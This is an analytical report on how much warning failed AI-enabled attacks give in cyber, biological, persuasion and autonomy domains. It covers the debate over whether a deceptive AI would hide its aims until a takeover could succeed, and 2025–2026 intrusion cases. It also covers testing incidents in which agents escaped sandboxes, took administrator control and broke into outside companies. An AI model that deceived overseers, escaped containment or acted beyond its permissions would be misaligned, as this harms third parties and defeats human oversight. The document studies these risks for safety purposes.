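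The jump may not have covered all of cyber offence. Mythos was clearly much better than earlier models at writing exploits for known flaws, which Epoch distinguishes from finding new flaws. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But much of the increase could have come from more searching, because the repair programme that came with the model included up to $100 million of free use. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

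Different cyber tests can also give different dates for the same model. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier on short hacking tasks, but on a long simulated attack it matched a model almost seven months older. A closing date for "cyber offence" therefore depends on which of the skills attackers need comes last.

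If Mythos's lead lasted and was specific to cyber, it brought the cyber threshold about seven months nearer without moving the others. In May, AISI could not tell whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Since then, two models have solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

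### Dangerous abilities that benchmarks barely cover

Most of the evidence for a general factor comes from tasks that a computer can mark. These tasks are cheap to run, and developers can also use them for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Cyber offence suits this kind of training because an exploit either works or fails. Persuasion and laboratory work suit it much less because success is slow to appear or hard to define. High correlations among coding, maths and science tests may therefore overstate how closely the four risk domains are linked.

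In biology, the tests mainly cover knowledge. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that models had far surpassed the expert baseline of 38% on its biology questions. But AISI says that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a researcher with a PhD can give, so it also tests whether models can write experimental procedures and work out why an experiment failed. These tests are closer to what a weapon-maker would need, but they still leave out work done by hand, such as keeping cells alive or noticing contamination.

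None of the time horizons above measures that manual skill. Self-driving is the only one of METR's domains that involves acting in the physical world, and its time horizon has grown the most slowly. If the time horizon for robots' laboratory work grew at the same pace, an eightfold increase would take five years. A person with AI advice might need much less time, since people already have hands and some practical sense. AI could therefore cross the biology threshold long before a machine could do the work alone.

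Persuasion has no obvious time horizon, because a message that takes an expert a week to write is not necessarily more convincing than one that takes an hour. Finding out whether larger models persuade people better requires experiments with human subjects. Even if progress in persuasion is slow, the closing date could still come early, because nobody has established how persuasive AI would need to be before people could no longer correct its effects.

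## Whether failed attempts are noticed

Detectability is the chance that someone notices an attempt, especially a failed one, and traces it to AI. A failed attempt gives no warning if nobody traces it to AI, and recognising it two years late shortens the warning time by two years.

Failed attempts can serve as a warning only if people or AI systems make them, the failures leave traces, someone looks for those traces, and whoever finds them works out that AI was involved. How far these conditions are met differs a good deal between domains.

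| Domain | Does anyone try and fail? | Does the failure leave a trace? | Does someone look? | Do they trace it to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Very often, because failing costs little | Usually, in computer logs | Yes, though often late | Sometimes, most easily if the developer runs the model |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Rarely | Little, if nobody falls ill | Seldom, without illness or a tip-off | Only if someone finds the attacker's AI records |
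| Persuasion | Constantly | Yes in public posts, seldom in private chats | Moderators and platforms do | Rarely, because the text looks human |
| Autonomous operation | Disputed, since a capable AI might wait | Usually, while the developer runs the agent | Developers and testers do | Easily inside the company, less so outside |

The number of failures can matter more than how visible each one is. Suppose that a failure leaves a trace 90% of the time, that someone examines the trace half the time, and that the examiner recognises AI's role one time in ten. Detectability, d, is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.5%. If N failures are independent, the chance that people recognise at least one is:

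1 − (1 − d)^N

If 500 break-ins fail, at least one will almost certainly be recognized, and the expected number is about 22. For two failed biological attacks, each as likely to be recognized as a failed break-in, the chance that at least one is recognized is only 9%.

Harm can be hard to trace to AI even when it is large. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, imagines an AI that controls intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest.

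### Whether a capable AI would fail first

The first table cell for autonomous operation is the hardest to fill. Three researchers debated the question in an exchange that began in late 2020 under Evan Hubinger's essay *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. Hubinger expected advanced AI systems to be much alike. If the first was deceptive and its developers missed this in training, the others would probably be deceptive too. They could then all act against people at the same time, and nobody would have seen a smaller failure beforehand.

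Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this story requires AI systems, taken together, to jump suddenly from hardly being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover. Shah thought the usual arguments against sudden jumps in one system's abilities apply equally to many systems together. People deceive each other at every level of skill, and everybody knows it happens, so Shah expected AI deception to become visible in the same way.

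Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered that an AI's first serious takeover attempt could succeed without a sudden jump in its abilities. He distinguished three skills: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether a takeover would currently succeed. All three could improve smoothly. But if an AI that wanted power learned to deceive people and judge its chances before it was able to take over, it would keep quiet until it was likely to win.

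Kokotajlo compared this to a mutiny. Sailors who plan to seize a ship have reason to hide the plan until enough of the crew will join them. So the captain may see no failed mutiny before the successful one, even though the crew's discontent and strength grew gradually.

Shah accepted that there may be no failed takeover before a successful one, but did not think this mattered much for predicting the future. Shah asked why an AI would deceive people only about taking over the world. An AI that also lied about smaller things would sometimes be caught, and Shah, unlike Kokotajlo, thought such obvious harm would make institutions much more careful. Hubinger, whose view was closer to Kokotajlo's, expected no warning shot for deception by default, though he thought a smaller one was more likely than a failed takeover.

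Kokotajlo then suggested that they quantify their views, and Shah gave rough odds for four levels of warning. Shah thought very minor warnings had already happened, such as when a robot hand rewarded for grasping a ball learned to look as if it was grasping it.

| Grade of warning | One of Shah's examples | Shah's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Some damage, mostly to reputation | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its user would disapprove | 95% |
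| Comparable to a crime | An AI runs a Ponzi scheme that its designers would not endorse | 90% |
| Major damage and huge news | An AI blows up a building after hiding its plan from everyone | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI tries and fails to seize control from humanity | 20% |

These odds apply only if there is no sudden jump in AI abilities and the problem is still unsolved in practice once AI systems able to cause that level of damage on purpose are doing a significant amount of work. Shah added the second condition because people might solve the problem before any warning, or the problem might never have existed. If there were a 40% chance that the problem was still unsolved, and no warnings occurred otherwise, the overall chance of a major warning would be 24% rather than 60%. Shah described the 20% mainly as an admission of ignorance.

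The disagreement depends partly on how well an AI can judge its own chances. An AI that acted only when it was at least 90% sure of success would fail at most one time in ten if its estimates were accurate. If it was overconfident and its real chance was 40%, it would fail six times in ten, and people would probably get their warning. Some evidence suggests that AI's ability to judge itself lagged behind its other skills in 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that the AI agent in a state-sponsored espionage campaign that year overstated its findings and invented results, so its operators had to check them. But this evidence covers only one model and one kind of task, and self-assessment could later overtake the other skills.

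The chance of an early failure also depends on how alike the systems are. If each kind of AI has a 5% chance of misjudging its position and acting too early, and every deployed system has the same judgement, the chance of an early failure is 5%. With ten kinds that make their mistakes independently, the chance of at least one early failure is about 40%. Kokotajlo thought Shah's arguments that AI systems will be varied were plausible. If they are varied, an early failure is more likely than the mutiny analogy suggests.

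Kokotajlo's point about failed takeovers seems right, and Shah largely granted it. Shah's reply still allows for smaller warnings, and the Hugging Face incident resembles the second grade of warning, since a person who broke into another company's systems would be committing a crime. The incident is less clearly a warning about deception. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the models were following their instructions, and blame the people who removed safeguards without properly isolating the test.

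Smaller failures also have to be noticed to serve as warnings. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, or leave the shortcuts they take out of their written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a finding from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that the share of shortcuts left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during one small training run.

While an agent runs on its developer's computers, the developer usually has a record of its actions and knows which model took them. An outside victim has less information. After one hacking test, AISI notified the software platform GitHub of malicious activity by AISI's own agents and helped remove what they had left behind. An escaped agent would have no tester to report it. Discussing such incidents in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology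 officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

### How long intruders stay unseen

Cyber offence has the best data on detection. Security companies measure dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got inside companies.

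A delay of 14 days has little effect on an interval of many months, but the longer delays matter more. At AISI's February estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, AI's time horizon for hacking grows by about 80% in 122 days. Mandiant also describes cases involving one backdoor, a hidden way back into a system, in which the delay averaged 393 days. The time horizon would grow almost sevenfold in that time, so investigators would be learning what attackers could do with models much weaker than those available by then.

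Traces can also disappear before anyone looks. Companies commonly keep computer logs for 90 days, so after 393 days they can no longer tell how the intruder got in. Some intruders delete the logs, and others use flaws that defenders do not know about. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that attackers now begin exploiting a flaw on average seven days before the software's maker releases a fix.

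Victims of cyber attacks often learn of them from someone else. In 52% of Mandiant's cases, the organisation found the first evidence itself, while outsiders informed it in 34% and the attackers did so in 14%. The attackers' share was 44% in ransomware cases, where criminals block access to data and demand payment. Some cyber crime is therefore noticed because the criminals must announce themselves to get paid. Spies and AI agents trying to avoid shutdown don't have this reason to reveal themselves.

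All these figures leave out intruders nobody has found, and Mandiant's median would probably be longer if it included them. The figures also describe mostly human attackers, and AI attackers may be easier to detect. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 the NCSC considered attacks by the models of the time noisy and fairly easy to detect.

That judgement may not last, because noisiness comes from how current models work and how people use them. The judgement also predates the jump in cyber capability that the NCSC described in December. There were signs of more AI-assisted attacks by then. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that no rise in attacks had yet matched the record rate of software repairs. In November, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen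 a marked rise since September, with incidents in several sectors.

The November report shows that organisations can recognise some of these attacks, but not how many quieter ones they missed. Part of the rise may come from better recognition, since by then the NCSC could name the attack software getting the most attention and investigators knew what to look for.

Tracing a break-in to AI remains harder than noticing it. According to the NCSC, the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would lack. A victim may therefore see much the same evidence whether a person or an AI did the work. Mandiant did not regard breaches in 2025 as the direct result of AI and attributed the vast majority to human and systemic failures. This is good evidence that AI was not yet the main cause of breaches, but weaker evidence about how often it helped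 attackers.

Developers can detect AI's role more easily because they can see what users ask their models to do. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025 and disclosed it in November. Developers can't see these requests when attackers run a model themselves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor copies after people download them. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of recent attacks partly to cheap, capable open models, so developers may see a shrinking share of AI-assisted crime.

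### Aum Shinrikyo's unnoticed attacks

Failed biological attacks can stay unrecognised for years. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried several times in the early 1990s to spread botulinum toxin or anthrax. The attacks caused no known illness, so doctors had nothing to report. The public learned what the cult had attempted only after its members released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo's subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Police then arrested many cult members, some of whom described the earlier attacks.

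In the summer of 1993, the Aum Shinrikyo cult tried to spread anthrax from its building in the Kameido district of Tokyo. Neighbors complained about a foul smell, and officials collected and stored a sample of liquid but did not identify it as anthrax. Hiroshi Takahashi and colleagues reported in *Emerging Infectious Diseases* in 2004 that laboratory tests between 1999 and 2001 had found anthrax bacteria in the sample. The bacteria matched cult members' account of where they had got them. A search in 1999 for people who might have caught the disease found none.

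Neighbours noticed something wrong and officials went to look, but they had no reason to suspect anthrax. Nobody recognised Aum's biological programme until about five years after the first attempts, when the cult had already killed people with a chemical weapon, so the failures gave the public no time to prepare.

Even when an attack caused visible harm, investigators did not immediately trace it to the cult. When Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, the police at first suspected a local resident whose wife was among the victims. If the subway attack had not led to the arrests, the police might have taken much longer to establish the cult's part in Matsumoto.

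Aum is only one group, and it acted long before modern AI. Laboratories can now identify bacteria much faster if someone thinks to send them a sample. To link a similar attempt to AI, investigators would also have to find the attacker's conversations with a model. A company that runs the model may have kept them, but with an open-weight model the only record may be on the attacker's computer.

Aum also kept trying although its weapons did not work, so it was poor at judging its own chances. If a group could use an AI adviser to learn that its plan was going to fail, it might wait until it had a better one. Kokotajlo's argument about AI systems that can accurately predict when they would win would then apply to human attackers as well, and there would be fewer failures to notice.

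### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

People can read an AI's attempt to persuade them without realizing that an AI wrote it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written arguments on r/changemyview, a forum on the discussion site Reddit where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and give a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

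The researchers used AI to post more than 1,700 comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. In some comments, the AI claimed to be a trauma counsellor or a victim of sexual assault. For one group of comments, another AI model guessed the user's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts so the argument could be tailored to them. The accounts earned more than 100 deltas. The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written comments, but the researchers did not.

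The experiment came to light because the researchers reported it, which a propagandist would have had no reason to do. They wrote to the forum's moderators in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, and the moderators told users in April. Reddit's chief lawyer said afterwards that the company had detected many of the fake accounts, but the forum's users did not learn from those detections that they were part of an AI experiment.

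The researchers' draft results suggested that the AI comments changed minds several times as often as human comments did. The researchers decided not to publish after the public objections, so those results are weak evidence of how persuasive the AI was. The case is better evidence about whether failed attempts are noticed. Most of the comments earned no delta, so hundreds of failed attempts at persuasion were on public view for months, but to readers they looked like ordinary arguments that had not convinced anyone.

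Private conversations are even harder to check, because no moderator or other user sees them. The person in the conversation is the most likely to notice a problem, but may see nothing to report if the AI has misled them.

### What visibility does to the length of an interval

Differences in how quickly failed attempts are noticed can make one domain seem to give much more warning than another, even if AI is advancing equally fast in both. Suppose the first failed attempts in cyber offence and biology both come in month 4, and both closing thresholds arrive in month 30. If investigators recognise the cyber failure after one month and the biological failure after 24, they have 25 months left before the threshold in cyber offence and two in biology.

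| Domain (invented figures) | First failure | Recognition | Closing threshold | Warning interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 30 | 25 months |
| Biological weapons | Month 4 | Month 28 | Month 30 | 2 months |

Defenders have longer to act in cyber, at 25 months, but only because people recognised the failure sooner. Dangerous biological capability did not develop faster or start later. Better disease surveillance could lengthen the biological interval without slowing AI, though it might also make biology look more dangerous at first, because more incidents would come to light.

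A lack of reported failures is also much less reassuring in some domains than in others. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that two AI-assisted biological attacks failed last year or that there were none. At the 4.5% detectability used earlier, hearing of no such attack should lower the estimated probability of two failures only from 50% to 48%. But hearing of no failed AI-assisted break-ins would practically rule out there having been 500 of them.

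## Cyber intrusions run with AI as warnings, 2025 and 2026

Most of what the public knows about AI-run break-ins comes from Anthropic, which disclosed two large campaigns in 2025. In both, the attackers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

### The extortion of 17 organisations

The campaign Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 hit healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of using ransomware. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) puts the demands at $75,000 or more, occasionally above $500,000. Claude helped choose which data to steal and studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand.

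Anthropic gave no figure for the AI's share of the work, and its descriptions vary. According to OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November the company wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop". Both descriptions can be true if the criminal gave the orders and Claude did the technical work.

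The August report says little about what went wrong. Some early attempts to hide malicious software from antivirus programs failed, and Claude then supplied alternatives. The report mentions no invented results and does not explain how or when Anthropic found the campaign. Jackson and colleagues date the campaign to early 2025, but The Hacker News (2025) puts the thefts in July, and Anthropic's November report dates its findings to June. Anthropic therefore probably disclosed the campaign between a few weeks and three months after detecting it.

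### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack on about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the attack with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Most of the attempts failed, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins.

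The attackers had built a program that split each operation into small technical jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude. They told Claude that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences, and each job looked harmless by itself. Claude explored the networks, looked for weaknesses and sorted the stolen data. Human operators picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack.

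Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each operation. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

The estimate seems to leave out the work of building the framework. People did that work, which Klein called the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Suppose an operation took 1,000 hours of tactical work, of which Claude did 850, and people had spent another 500 hours building the framework. Claude's share of the total would be 57% rather than 85%. That share would rise with each reuse of the framework, reaching 81% after ten such operations.

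Claude gave its operators some false results, including passwords that did not work and public information presented as an important discovery. Anthropic considered the need to check every result an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, gave the best account of the detection in testimony to Congress in December 2025. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). One of Anthropic's monitoring systems raised an alarm in mid-September, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and staff then spent ten days investigating and banning accounts. Anthropic told the public on 13 November, two months after detection and about two and a half months after the attacks began.

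### What the critics doubted

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the November report, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other organisations can search for in their own systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that good incident reports usually include them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, added that the techniques were all standard and that existing tools could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories but did not want to make them public.

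Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but asked which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to step in. Klein accepted part of this criticism, saying that the operation was not fully automatic and that one operator with Claude had done the work of about ten people. Anthropic had also overstated the attack's speed. A day after publication, it corrected "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is still much faster than a person can work.

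The AI researcher Yann LeCun went further and accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, The Stack reported. Even if he were right about Anthropic's motives, that would not make the report false.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, also questioned why Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to catch them when they have models of their own. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. If so, the campaign was unusually easy to notice, and groups that prefer secrecy may have been doing similar things unobserved.

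The critics were right that outsiders could not check the 80% to 90% figure, and nobody has confirmed it since. But their doubts that AI could do most of the work in a real intrusion look weaker after the 2026 cases, one of which became known through a different company.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Between December 2025 and early 2026, one unidentified person used Claude to break into Mexican government agencies and steal tax and voter records. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, published the findings on 25 February. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported that the activity lasted about a month. Check Point (2026), another security company, says it lasted two months, until mid-February, and counts nine agencies.

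*Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. It also said that Claude Opus 4.6, one of its newest models at the time, included probes that could disrupt such misuse.

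Gambit's researchers discovered the breach only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled. Anthropic seems to have learned of the breach from Gambit, although a few months earlier its own monitoring had caught the espionage campaign within two weeks.

### Later cases

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations the company had stopped since December 2025. By then, the Chinese group's methods had spread to criminals and lone activists, partly because free software now does much of what the group's framework did.

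A single French-speaking activist attacked political parties, news media and think tanks in Europe, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals thought to belong to the ShinyHunters group took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a Russian espionage operation, agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used agents to search for unknown flaws in network equipment, and the agents produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

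A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but every route failed. Success might have let criminals use a more capable model before its developer considered it ready for release.

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. None of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack, though some used previously undocumented flaws. AI mainly reduced the work needed for familiar attacks, so one person could run many of them at once.

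This report gives indicators of compromise for several cases, which addresses part of the earlier criticism. It also describes a new difficulty in tracing attacks. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it.

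Some people linked the theft to AI before anyone had published evidence of how it happened. The day after the theft, Sinkewicz (2026) quoted a prediction of a wave of AI attacks in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*. Roberts (2026) wrote in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* that AI would soon make such thefts worse. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was making hacking "so much easier now", and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) interpreted this as blaming AI for the breach.

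*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Binance's incident report of 3 November, in which AI plays a small part. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and, after several interviews, sent a coding test that contained malicious software. On 20 October, nine days before the theft, they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers.

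Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argues that this tool was the only new element and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps. His account fits the incident report better than Zhao's remark does. The attackers may have used AI to write messages or software, but no step in the published timeline required it. The theft is good evidence that companies create new weaknesses when they give AI tools access to sensitive systems. Although the loss was far larger than any ransom demanded in the 2025 extortion, the theft is poor evidence of what AI can do for an attacker.

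### How much warning the cases gave

| Case | Activity began | AI's role became public | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations | June or July 2025, probably | August 2025 | Not stated |
| Espionage campaign | About early September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic |
| Mexican agencies | December 2025 | 25 February 2026 | Gambit Security |
| Operations in Anthropic's 2026 report | Various dates | September 2026 | Mostly Anthropic |
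| Binance theft | June 2026 | 3 November 2026 | Binance |

The extortion campaign is the best candidate for the opening event in cyber offence because it was publicly reported and Anthropic's records tied it to AI. An earlier date is possible, since Klein's team had seen people copying chatbot output into malicious software and phishing messages in March 2025. But AI was closer to a writing aid in those cases, while it carried out parts of the attack in the extortion campaign.

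The campaign also came when models were less capable than they would be a year later. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling in six months, which would quadruple them in a year. At AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, the time horizon for hacking grows almost sixfold in a year. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks starting in September 2026, so organisations had about a year between the first well-documented case and that rise.

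The full warning interval has no agreed end date. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a rough substitute, which gives an interval of about 13 months from August 2025. That is probably too short, because criminals do not have free use of the strongest models. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's 2026 report used its Fable or Mythos models. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind the best closed ones, as AISI found for one model, attackers could first run a model as capable as Astra, without its safeguards, between January and April 2027. The interval would then be 17 to 20 months, or 14 to 17 if counted from the November disclosure.

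Slow disclosure took away some of this warning time. The espionage campaign became public about two and a half months after it started, and at AISI's rate the time horizon would grow by about 45% in that period. Anthropic's September report came about nine months after the company had stopped the oldest cases it described, and the horizon would have almost quadrupled in that time. Anthropic had shared intelligence with partners in the meantime, but most potential victims were not partners.

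Nearly all the well-documented cases involve Claude, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of its own models. The first intrusion run with AI may therefore have been an earlier attack that used another model and that nobody traced to AI.

### Misuse of obedient models

As in the extortion campaign, Claude worked towards its users' goals in all the later operations, sometimes because they had lied to it. These cases are good evidence that training a model to refuse can fail. Agents that break rules without being told to, as some did in tests in 2026, are much better evidence about whether an AI would pursue its own aims.

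The invented results that hindered the attackers in the espionage campaign were much more likely to be errors than sabotage. A model secretly resisting its users could produce the same false reports, but models also invent facts when they help people with ordinary work.

The cases give some information about what a disobedient agent could do. By 2026, agents were breaking into several organisations at once for hours or days with little supervision, and an agent acting against its owners could use the same skills. It would also need servers, accounts and money, which the human attackers in these operations supplied themselves or stole with the AI's help.

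## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in tests as warnings about autonomy

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. Most of the known cases happened during tests of hacking skill, in which testers give a model a practice target and switch off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. The first case became public in July, and by the end of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AISI had disclosed cases of their own.

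### Sixty-four days of warning at OpenAI

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later published a technical report that dates the earlier signs of trouble, so the warning interval inside one organisation can be measured. This interval ends with serious harm to an outsider, which is a much lower bar than a closing threshold.

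| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed at the time | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a first stray file to an internal service | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | 82 |
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to get internet access | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | 64 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet and exchange messages | An internal team, at about this time | 46 |
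| 27 June | Monitoring software raises an alert | Security staff, who let the run continue | 14 |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage | Security staff, who make repairs | 6 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 0 |

The better starting date is 8 May, because by then the agent was trying to get round a restriction, whereas a stray file is weak evidence. That gives an interval of 64 days. An internal team first noticed something after 18 days, and the alert came 32 days later, leaving 14 days.

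The alert of 27 June was accurate. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using an internal service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. After the second alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, so they shut it down and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages between agents, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Staff seem to have treated the problem as a fault in one piece of software, although the agents were likely to look for another way out.

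The agents also got better at this during the delay, so the danger grew in what is usually considered time for defenders. OpenAI trained the main model involved during the same weeks when agents were reaching the internet and leaving each other messages, and the training sometimes rewarded runs that used off-limits infrastructure. OpenAI's later review found that such probing became more common over one training run.

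The attack moved much faster than the response. The agents gained administrator access less than 13 hours after first running code on Hugging Face's servers. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds. In its first statement, OpenAI credited Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping the activity on the company's systems. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the discovery on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI connected its discovery to the break-in on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

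Later findings may shorten the interval. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who keeps a running list of these cases, includes an attack by OpenAI's agents in May on RubyGems, a public library of software. Outside researchers reported the attack in September. If it marks the end of the interval, which began on 8 May, the interval lasted at most 23 days. The same group of researchers had already found OpenAI's agents exchanging messages on public wikis. Fortune (2026) reports that they then found traces on 12 more websites, some from before the period they had first reported.

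### Intrusions in other organisations' tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found intrusions in six, about one in 23,500. It found all three incidents within two days of starting to look, but the earliest dated from April, so traces had been in its files for about three months or more. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

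In tests at AISI, agents used false identities to approach real people and tried to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

AISI ended every run within about an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. In the meantime, the defence depended on people. A maintainer of the project refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in a sealed environment. AISI considers the margin between failure and success narrow in several cases. The agents' actions began four days after OpenAI's public disclosure, in a test with open internet access and no live monitoring. AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

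Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann adds in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model changed the other company's internal systems. Meta learned of the incident from Irregular, the outside firm running the test, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Irregular says the model did nothing sophisticated.

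Irregular was also involved in Anthropic's three incidents and in a case at Google. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Google had known since July but thought the intrusions too minor to disclose, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Willison quotes.

| Whose model or test | When agents acted | First detection | Public disclosure | Delay from action to disclosure |
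|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Anthropic | April onwards | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| AISI | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | By 5 August | About 11 days |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5 August | Unknown |
| Google | May | By July | 18 September | 110–140 days |

A reported case involving the Chinese developer Moonshot is milder. Its model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test by the research firm Frontier Security, but used its access to look up answers and attacked nobody, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. But Kimi K3 has open weights, and the researchers warned that hostile users could run it too, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing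 Environment, Researchers Say*.

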